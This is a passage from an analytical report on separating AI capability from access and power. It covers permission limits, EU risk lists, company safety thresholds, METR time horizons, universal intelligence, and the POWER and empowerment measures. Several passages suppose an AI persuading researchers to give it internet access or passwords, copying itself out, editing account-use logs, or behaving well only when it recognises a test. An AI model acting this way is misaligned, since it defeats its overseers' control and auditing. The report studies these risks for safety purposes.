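
D is the right answer. A would classify too much, while B and C could reveal top secret material to the analyst. Pistillo and colleagues list four affordances, including access to the notes and the classified networks, and ten permissions. They remove only two permissions. The assistant may no longer write its own marks into the notes or use unmarked lines in summaries. It can still suggest marks and summarise the lines that already had them, so it can still do everything D requires.

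Both restrictions are necessary. If the assistant could still write marks into the notes, it could mark a doubtful line unclassified and then use that line in a summary without breaking the rule about unmarked lines. If it could use unmarked lines, it could follow option C without marking anything.

The assistant keeps all four affordances, so its limits depend on the agency enforcing the permissions, which Pistillo and colleagues assume it can do. Enforcement may be difficult, because the assistant has to read the unmarked lines to suggest marks for them, and software can't easily tell whether a sentence in a summary drew on one of those lines. The agency could instead run the assistant twice, once with all the notes to suggest marks and once with only the marked lines to write the summary. The copy that wrote the summary would then lack both the affordance and the permission to use the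 unmarked lines.

The question is an illustration, and Pistillo and colleagues don't report testing a model on it. They acknowledge that tests of this kind can be unrealistic and incomplete, and that a model may recognise them as tests. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test would give no wrong answers to work back from. With multiple-choice questions, somebody also has to think of each harmful action before the model can choose it. The method is therefore better at finding unnecessary permissions that allow familiar mistakes than at anticipating new mistakes.

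### The EU's list of risk sources

European regulators treat access as a source of risk separate from ability. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice published in July 2025, lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm, and separately lists 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". Several entries on different lists concern similar dangers, though the code doesn't match the lists item by item.

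| From the list of capabilities | From the list of affordances and other sources |
|---|---|
| "capabilities to control physical systems" | access to "physical systems including critical infrastructure" |
| "capabilities to operate autonomously" | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" |
| "offensive cyber capabilities" | "vulnerability of the specific environment potentially affected by the model" |
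| "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" | "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)" |

Besides tools and accounts, the affordance list includes the number of users, how easily somebody could remove the model's guardrails, and the balance between attack and defence. The vulnerability of the environment is closer to what this report calls opportunity. A company could use the list to check that it had considered everything, but not to measure how much access a model has.

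The lists affect what companies must do if they sign the code, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a change materially undermines its reasons for thinking that a model's risks are acceptable. Examples include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power used to run the model). If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the result on the market. This is close to the audits that Sharkey and colleagues proposed, although the company carries out the assessment itself, usually with some outside testing.

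The Act has a much simpler test for which models these duties cover. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. A company can calculate this number before training begins, with little room for dispute. But the number is the same whether the model runs on an offline computer or controls a dam. Other parts of the Act regulate AI systems according to their use.

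Training compute is also only a rough guide to ability. Toh and Jain note that its relation to capability shifts as developers find more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The threshold can also cover models that are no longer especially advanced. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. They suggested that the Commission raise it or consider other factors, including capability.

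Capability is also the main consideration when signatories decide how much risk to accept. The code tells them to set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they may also use propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. Affordances help signatories identify risks and can trigger a new assessment, but a signatory could set its tiers without mentioning affordances.

### How companies set their thresholds

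METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI developers and found that nine used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. NVIDIA was an exception because its risk categories also depended on a model's intended use and autonomy. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

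OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Some thresholds assume access the model may not have yet. The Critical level for cybersecurity includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Critical level for biology includes a model that people could connect to laboratory equipment to make a dangerous agent from start to finish.

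These thresholds are close to absolute capabilities, since they describe what a model could do with suitable tools, whether or not anybody has supplied them. A company can't stay under one just by withholding the tools. Later, when it chooses safeguards, OpenAI considers how people will use the model. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, does depend on legal compute thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments of what the model could do.

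Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google considers affordances when identifying possible risks, and the scale of a release when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. But if a model reaches none of the levels, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed for severe harm. Later versions need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable. A company that followed these rules alone could give a model below the critical levels much wider access without assessing it again. Google partly allows for this by testing models with the kinds of software and computing power that people are likely to add.

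Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to using access as a threshold. Its table has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", which includes a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on ability, and the one for automated research depends on ability or the pace of progress.

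A model could cross this last threshold without further training if staff came to rely on it and gave it more passwords. Its developer could bring it back below the threshold by taking the passwords away, but this wouldn't work if the threshold were based on ability alone. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that sabotage won't happen, which might include dividing up internal access as well as testing the models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

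Thresholds that include access may become more attractive as abilities get harder to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its then-current threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company can count a model's accounts more easily than it can prove that the model lacks a skill. Still, people can disagree about when access becomes "extensive", and a company that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to define the word narrowly.

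### Whether access and ability are independent

The main objection to separating access from ability is that a system's reachable capabilities depend on both. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this themselves with a hypothetical dangerous system that can affect the world only through one terminal, where it exchanges messages with researchers. If it were skilled enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would be small but its reachable capabilities dangerously large. A less persuasive system at the same terminal might never gain more access.

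Greater skill enlarges *B*(*A*), what the system can do with each set of affordances *A*, and also increases the number of such sets it can reach. Sharkey and colleagues accept that affordances and absolute capabilities "may become positively correlated" when absolute capabilities are high. Thieves have more reason to steal a very capable model, and such a model is more likely to be able to copy itself out of the company's computers. Either could give it affordances that nobody intended it to have.

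Proponents of the framework can reply that two things may be correlated and still be worth measuring separately. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a doctor who needs a patient's weight still uses a scale. A company can give two models of very different ability the same account with limited permissions, or give one model two accounts with different permissions. An auditor can therefore assess the access people have granted separately from the model's ability, and most of the framework concerns that kind of access.

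Sharkey and colleagues also don't claim that restricting access would make every system safe. They call for more auditing as capability grows, even when access is limited, and for caution about developing highly capable systems at all. Stix and colleagues describe their framework as a complement to research on capabilities, useful now and in the near future. Restrictions will work on a system that is too weak to get around them, even if nobody knows exactly how capable it is.

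This last reply works only if somebody can tell whether the system is too weak. Developers could test this by putting it in a closed environment with some tempting ways out and watching whether it gains more access. That would measure reachable capabilities fairly directly, without a full list of absolute ones. But a system that recognised the test might not try to get out, and containing a system in one environment wouldn't guarantee safety in another with more trusting staff.

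The objection is most serious for the proposal to audit every expansion of access. If a system persuades a researcher to lend it a password, nobody files a request, so an auditor who reviews staff requests will miss the new access. To catch it, someone has to compare the accounts the system uses with the ones the company approved. This works only if the records of account use are accurate, and a system with administrator credentials may be able to change them.

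## Whether capability can be defined without reference to power

If skill and access are separate factors, people should be able to say how capable a system is without mentioning what it could get or control. Carlsmith, however, defines advanced capability in terms of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". He admits that the tasks that grant power can change dramatically as society and technology change. A system could therefore gain or lose advanced capability without any change to its weights.

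During the Second World War, British codebreakers used electromechanical machines called bombes to find the daily settings of the German Enigma cipher. A working replica does that job as well today as the original did in 1941, but it no longer gives its owner any power because nobody's secrets depend on Enigma any more. Skill at hacking could also stop giving its owner power if software became very secure.

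Carlsmith's definition isn't strictly circular, because it requires only that a capable system be good at tasks that bring power to those who do them well. A system in a sealed room might be excellent at those tasks and still have no power. But the definition makes it harder to test the claim that power follows from capability. If a very skilled system never gained any power, a defender of the claim could reply that its skills were the wrong sort. A fair test needs a measure of capability that people can apply before they know how much power the system gains.

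Mentioning power suits Carlsmith's purpose, which is to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously. He also gives a stricter threshold, which he prefers, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold doesn't mention power, but it depends on which tasks an economy contains and on what workers and electricity cost. Elsewhere he uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of mental abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly not for success in achieving objectives. That is closer to capability in the narrow sense, but a list of abilities gives no way to compare a better planner with a better communicator.

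### Performance on standard tasks

One alternative is to give every system the same tasks and count how many it completes. The best-known current measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, which gauges the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can do by how long they take a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

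*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* is how sharply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1, an agent with a horizon of two hours would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The hours are human hours. As METR (2026) pointed out in January, the horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

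*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's model o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after that paper. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models' skills were also getting harder to measure.

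None of this involves power, since an agent that fixes a program gets the same credit whether similar programs run banks or toys. But the horizon does depend on the tools METR provides. METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task, and generally gives the human experts the "same instructions and affordances". When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because old models such as GPT-2 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. A horizon therefore describes a model together with a standard scaffold and its tools.

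A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a very long horizon on checkable tasks may still be poor at deciding what to research next.

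The horizons also depend on how long the tasks are taken to require of humans. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizon lengths in hours.

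Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them half an hour. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

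Comparing AI systems with people could reintroduce a version of Carlsmith's problem. If METR timed its experts again after they got better software, the experts would finish sooner, the tasks would count as shorter, and a model's horizon would fall although the model hadn't changed. METR can avoid this by keeping the old times. Concern about power still affects which tasks METR chooses, since the November update deliberately covers skills relevant to speeding up AI research. But the scores would stay the same if those skills stopped giving anyone power.

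### Averaging over every environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

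- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
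- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after weighting each by 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>.

One environment might be a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the agent wins a reward for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair. But *E* also contains games with biased coins, where an agent that notices the bias and changes its guess will do better.

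The weights favour simple environments. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 will guess that 10 comes next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

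Averaging over environments also helps separate skill from luck. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one at a time. Anyone who says yes gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says yes. A sensible player has learned to say yes by then and will die, while somebody who missed the pattern might survive. That game alone would rank the two players wrongly. For the same reason, an AI system that gained power in the actual world might have been lucky rather than able.

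Legg and Hutter's formula solves Carlsmith's problem completely, because it makes no reference to the actual world. Hacking or persuasion raises an agent's score only in environments that reward it, and the formula weights those environments by the length of their descriptions, whether or not anything like them exists. Affordances belong entirely to the environment, since the agent only sends symbols such as "left" or "up", and the environment determines whether "left" moves a piece on a board or a billion pounds between banks.

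But the score is a poor guide to power. A program that described a country, including its banks, army and politics, would presumably be extremely long. If it were 1,000 bits longer than the program for a simple game, the game would count 2<sup>1000</sup> times as much toward the score. An agent could therefore run the country brilliantly and barely raise its score. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that remembers how well its past actions worked, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

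Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well humans would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If that is right, humans would have an unremarkable score despite being the most powerful species on Earth.

The choice of reference computer is a further problem. Switching to another computer changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits can change a weight a thousandfold. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess would have a very short description, and Deep Blue might score well. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change for this reason. They suggest using only simple reference computers, and expect the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But Hutter and Jan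 Leike later concluded, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that this kind of intelligence score is entirely subjective because it depends so heavily on the reference computer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. One reason to doubt that basis is that an agent's performance in simple environments matters more only if the agent is likely to encounter them, which depends on where people put it.

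No program can compute *K* for every environment, so a real test could only sample environments. The formula excludes access, but it includes propensity because the score depends on the reward an agent actually earns. An agent that could earn rewards but didn't pursue them would get a low score.

### What a system could do with any tool

Sharkey and colleagues avoid choosing either tasks or weights. They define a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances, so changes in the world can't expand or reduce them. The difficulty is that "any" puts no limit on those affordances.

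Suppose somebody connects a thermostat's switch to an alarm in a laboratory, and the scientists there agree to design a vaccine whenever it sounds. The thermostat can now get a vaccine designed by clicking. Similar arrangements would work for any other result and any system that can produce a signal. Let *B*(*A*) again be what a system can do with affordances *A*. For every result *X*, some set of affordances *A* brings about *X* on receiving any signal, so *X* belongs to *B*(*A*). All systems that can produce a signal would then have the same absolute capabilities, and training could never add to them. Sharkey and colleagues clearly don't mean this, since they say absolute capabilities may increase a lot during training.

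Their example of a system that uses a calculator to add six-digit numbers is a milder case. The calculator does the adding, but the system, unlike a thermostat, has to choose the right keys.

One could credit a system only for its own contribution by subtracting what an agent acting at random would achieve with the same tools. The thermostat would then get no credit for the vaccine, because random clicks would also set off the laboratory's alarm. The system with the calculator would get some credit, since random key presses would almost never produce the right sum.

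But this fails if somebody designs the tool around a particular system. The scientists could agree to start only if the clicks matched the exact pattern this thermostat will produce over the next week. A random switch would almost certainly miss that pattern, so the thermostat would still get the credit.

Whoever defines capability therefore has to exclude contrived tools. One could give less weight to tools that take longer to describe, but that leads back to something like Legg and Hutter's formula, which depends on a reference computer. One could also allow only tools in common use, such as browsers and command lines, but then the measure depends on standard equipment, as METR's does.

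Sharkey and colleagues also list scaffolding both as part of an AI system and as one of its affordances. Adding a scaffold can increase absolute capability if the scaffold is part of the system, but by definition it can't if the scaffold is an affordance. Their comparison of two general systems is more helpful. It relies on the intuition that the more capable system has learned almost everything the other has, and more. Connecting the thermostat to a system that can design vaccines doesn't mean the thermostat has learned to design them.

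### What philosophers count as a person's own

Philosophers have had similar trouble with the word "can". In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because he had a suitable larynx and nervous system. He also wrote that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he couldn't speak Finnish. Both statements are true, because saying that somebody can do something means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Lewis's speaking Finnish was compatible with the facts about his anatomy but not with his lack of training in the language.

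A pianist in a room without a piano has the *general ability* to play but not the *specific ability*, which also requires a piano, free hands and anything else she needs to play at that moment. The general ability is her own, but it assumes an ordinary piano. She still counts as able to play if she would struggle on a piano with half its keys missing, and someone doesn't count as a pianist just because he can switch on a piano that plays itself. By the same standard, an AI model's own abilities would include what it can do with an ordinary browser, but not what a tool would do for anyone who switched it on.

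The political theorist Peter Morriss makes a similar distinction in *Power* (1987) between *ability*, what somebody can do when conditions are suitable, and *ableness*, what they can do in their actual conditions. A pianist who sells her piano still has the ability to play but not the ableness. Ableness is close to practical power, since it includes resources and opportunities. But Morriss regards both as kinds of power that differ only in the conditions they refer to, so he wouldn't expect anyone to define ability without reference to power.

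Morriss also warns against confusing a power with the things that provide it, an error he calls the vehicle fallacy. People commit it when they count a country's tanks and conclude that they know what its army can do. An auditor who treated a list of an agent's accounts as a measure of its power would make the same mistake.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges societies by what they enable their members to do and be. She distinguishes *internal capabilities*, developed through education and practice, from *combined capabilities*, which also require social, political and economic conditions that let people use them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under a government that jails its critics has only the internal capability for political speech. Laws therefore affect combined capabilities, much as software-enforced permissions affect an AI agent's practical power.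 Nussbaum wants governments to supply the missing conditions, whereas people who worry about AI often want to withhold such conditions from AI systems.

Not all of these distinctions settle what counts as part of a system. The model mentioned earlier, which needs an attack tool's manual in its instructions, is a hard case. Whether it has the general ability to carry out a cyberattack, or ability in Morriss's sense, depends on whether suitable conditions include a manual, as they usually would for a human engineer. Nussbaum's distinction gives a clearer answer, because the model has developed only the skill of following manuals, and the manual itself is external.

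But Nussbaum acknowledges that her line isn't sharp either, because people usually acquire internal capabilities by using them and may lose them if they never get the chance. A model's stored weights don't deteriorate from disuse as a pianist's skill does, but an agent can get better at whatever it had access to practise if it keeps notes on its work or if developers later train it on records of that work. So access and skill can affect each other over time even if they are distinct at any one moment.

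### The same word with nearly the opposite meaning

Some organisations deliberately include access in capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which is meant to help organisations govern AI agents. It defines capabilities as the actions a system can take by itself "over the tools and resources it has access to", and its examples include running code, making payments and "Internet & Search Access".

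Khoo and colleagues call an agent's components and design *affordances*, including its tools, access controls, memory, instructions and the language model itself. This nearly reverses how Sharkey and colleagues use "capability" and "affordance". If a company disconnects an agent from the internet, Khoo and colleagues would say that the agent's capabilities shrink, while Sharkey and colleagues would say that its absolute capabilities stay the same. If the company replaces the model with a cleverer one, Khoo and colleagues would say that an affordance has changed. The reversal is incomplete because Khoo and colleagues also count planning and choosing the right tool as capabilities, and these are skills in the ordinary sense.

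This usage suits an organisation with many agents, which can more easily write one rule for every agent that can make payments than a rule for each tool. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and soon out of date, because several search tools let an agent do much the same thing, while a single connection to the code-sharing site GitHub lets it do many different things. But readers need to know whether an agent has an unskilled model or a brilliant one with hardly any tools, and "this agent has few capabilities" could describe either.

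### Capability in a stated setting

Capability can be defined without reference to power if the definition specifies the tasks, the tools, the instructions, the time and compute allowed, and what counts as success. A system's capability is then what it would achieve under those conditions if it tried. METR's time horizon roughly measures this. A bombe is as good at finding Enigma settings today as it was in 1941, but whether that gives anyone power depends on who still uses Enigma.

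People have to give up a single ranking of systems for all settings. If one agent completes 70% of some tasks with a command line and 20% without it, while another completes 50% and 40%, neither is simply more capable. But when one system does better in every setting anyone cares about, as current models do compared with GPT-2, people can call it more capable without naming the setting and not mislead anybody. Most everyday claims that a new model is more capable are probably of this kind.

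People will still choose test settings because of what they fear or want. An auditor worried about sabotage will test an agent on a company's code rather than on chess, and should probably allow more tools than the agent has now, since somebody may add them later. The auditor's worry doesn't decide the result, just as a doctor who orders a blood test because she suspects anaemia may find that the patient doesn't have it.

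Researchers could score systems in a fixed setting and then check whether higher-scoring systems gain more access from the same starting accounts, as they should if power follows from capability. A strong relationship would be much more informative if the scores came from tasks such as mathematics or debugging than if they came from tasks such as talking people into revealing passwords, which already measure how good a system is at getting access. Skill and access are hardest to separate for persuasion and hacking, which are also among the skills people worry about most.

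## Formal measures that describe what an environment allows

A test like METR's puts different agents in the same setting to see which does best. Researchers can also assume an agent that always makes the best possible choices and work out how much a particular setting would let it do. Two measures of this kind, POWER and empowerment, quantify affordances and opportunity but not skill.

### A model of an agent and its surroundings

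A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical description of a world that an agent affects one step at a time. Its *states* are the situations the world could be in, and its *actions* are what the agent can do. Its *transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. *Rewards* are numbers that represent how well each state serves the agent's goal. The *discount rate*, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

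The affordances of the agent with access to a payment system lie in the actions and the transitions. Its account gives it the action "send payment", and the transitions determine where the money goes. A limit enforced by software is also part of the transitions, because attempting a forbidden payment changes nothing, while a written instruction can only influence the agent's policy.

Opportunity lies in the current state. For example, a fraudulent payment that fails when the clerk is at her desk succeeds when she is at lunch.

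An agent's policy depends on its capability, because a more skilled agent chooses better from the same actions, but it also depends on its propensity. An agent that never sends a fraudulent payment may not know how to get one past the clerk, or it may have no tendency to try, and its policy could be identical in both cases. Isolating capability would require testing how good a policy the agent finds for each of many possible goals.

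The division also depends on what counts as one action. If "persuade the clerk" is an action, any agent that has it can persuade her without skill. If each action is a single keystroke, the agent can type any possible email, including one that would persuade her, if one exists. Only a skilled agent would find that email, and an ideal agent would always find it.

### Two ways to measure a state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function, *R*, which assigns a reward to every state, and define the POWER of a state *s* as

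POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>∗</sup>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>∗</sup>(*s*, *γ*) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from *s*, and E<sub>*R*</sub> is the average over the chosen range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and to 100 when *γ* is 0.99.

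Empowerment is older and does not mention rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005, wanted one quantity that would explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money. Their answer was that each of these gives its owner more options. They built on Gibson's view that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there, and defined empowerment as

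max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′)

where *A* is a sequence of actions of some chosen length and *S*′ is what the agent's sensors detect afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that the sensor reading reveals, on average, about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, including at random. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. The capacity of a telephone line depends on the line and not on how interesting the callers are, and empowerment similarly depends on the connection between an agent's actions and its sensors.

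Suppose an agent must move from its current state to one of *n* end states of its choice, where it will stay for ever. The rewards of the end states are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An ideal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, *M*, and collects *γM* + *γ*²*M* + *γ*³*M* + ... = *γM*/(1 − *γ*). The fraction in the definition cancels everything except *M*, so POWER is the average value of *M*. The chance that all *n* rewards are below some number *x* between 0 and 1 is *x*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the average of *M* is *n*/(*n* + 1). In this simple case, the result holds for any *γ* between 0 and 1.

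An agent's empowerment is the most information its actions can convey through its final position. This maximum is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, reached when the agent chooses each of the *n* possible end states equally often.

| End states | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3/4 | about 1.58 bits |

An agent with a single end state has no influence, so its empowerment is zero. Its POWER is still 1/2 because an outcome it didn't choose is worth 1/2 on average. As the number of end states *n* grows, POWER approaches 1, while empowerment rises by one bit each time *n* doubles.

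Both measures count outcomes regardless of how much they matter to anyone else. An agent that can permanently set a display to any number from 1 to 1,000 has a POWER of 0.999 and an empowerment of almost 10 bits, while an agent that can only decide whether to open a dam scores 0.667 and 1 bit. One could calculate POWER with reward functions that treat all the numbers on the display as nearly equal, but one would first have to decide which differences between outcomes are important.

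### Replacing the agent

In a state from which three end states are available, an agent so weak that it picks one at random gets an average reward of 1/2, while an ideal agent gets 3/4. That state has a POWER of 3/4 and an empowerment of 1.58 bits whichever agent is in it, because both definitions take a maximum over everything an agent could do there. Training the weak agent would raise its average reward without changing either measure.

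Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. For example, some policy leads the reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They also define a version of POWER that uses the policies a particular agent would find. Effective empowerment changes empowerment in a similar way.

The original measures are useful for comparing settings. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about, and calculate it for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi can always try to pick up a passenger, but this does nothing unless somebody is waiting on its square. Over three steps, empowerment was generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, where walls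 block some moves. It also rose on squares close to a waiting passenger. Since the taxi has the same six actions everywhere, this rise reflects an added opportunity rather than an added affordance.

### Where the measures disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment gives the wrong answer in some simple environments. One problem is that it depends on how many steps ahead one chooses to look. For example, a robot might move between a central hall and three side rooms, without being able to stay where it is. If it starts in the hall, it is in one of the three rooms after any odd number of moves, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After any even number it is back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero, and this alternation continues however far ahead one looks. POWER converges because it adds up rewards over the whole future. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it approaches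 5/8 as *γ* approaches 1, which is halfway between the hall's expected reward of 1/2 and the best room's expected reward of 3/4.

Turner and colleagues' other example concerns choices along the way. Suppose a traveller will spend one night in one of two towns and then settle permanently in one of two cities. In one country, the towns' only roads lead to different cities, so choosing a town also determines the city. In another, both towns have roads to both cities. The traveller's empowerment is 1 bit in both countries, whether measured one step ahead or two, because she can reach two places at either step. Her POWER is higher in the second country because she can choose the better town and the better city separately. With uniformly distributed rewards and *γ* at 0.5, it is about 0.617 in the first country and 0.667 in the second.

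Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to handle such cases. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for measuring the whole sequence of sensor readings instead of only the last one. Measured that way, the traveller's empowerment is 1 bit in the country with separate roads and 2 bits in the other.

A more important difference for AI safety is that empowerment includes only effects the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately. They point out that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a certain neuron fire, but you would never know you had this control if you couldn't perceive the result. Similarly, if an agent can delete records in a database it can't read, the deletions add nothing to its empowerment, even though the company that owns the database would notice them. POWER can include them, because rewards depend on the state of the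 world whether or not the agent sees it.

### Voting power

Political theorists have long measured the power of a position separately from the ability of whoever holds it. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures a committee member's power as the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote would decide the result. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965.

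In the council of the European Economic Community in 1958, West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass by qualified majority. For any one country, the other five could vote in 32 ways. West Germany's vote was decisive in 10 of them and Belgium's in 6, but Luxembourg's was never decisive. The other countries' votes in favour always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg could never turn 11 votes into 12.

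A brilliant diplomat might well have persuaded Belgium to change its vote, but she would not have raised Luxembourg's index. POWER and empowerment have the same limitation.

The index is closely related to both POWER and empowerment. If everybody voted at random, Luxembourg would still be on the winning side half the time, just as an agent with a single end state has a POWER of 1/2. Penrose therefore measured power by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeded one half. A member who already knows how everyone else will vote has an empowerment of 1 bit when their vote is decisive and zero when it isn't, and the index is the average of these values.

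### Whether agents need to be optimal

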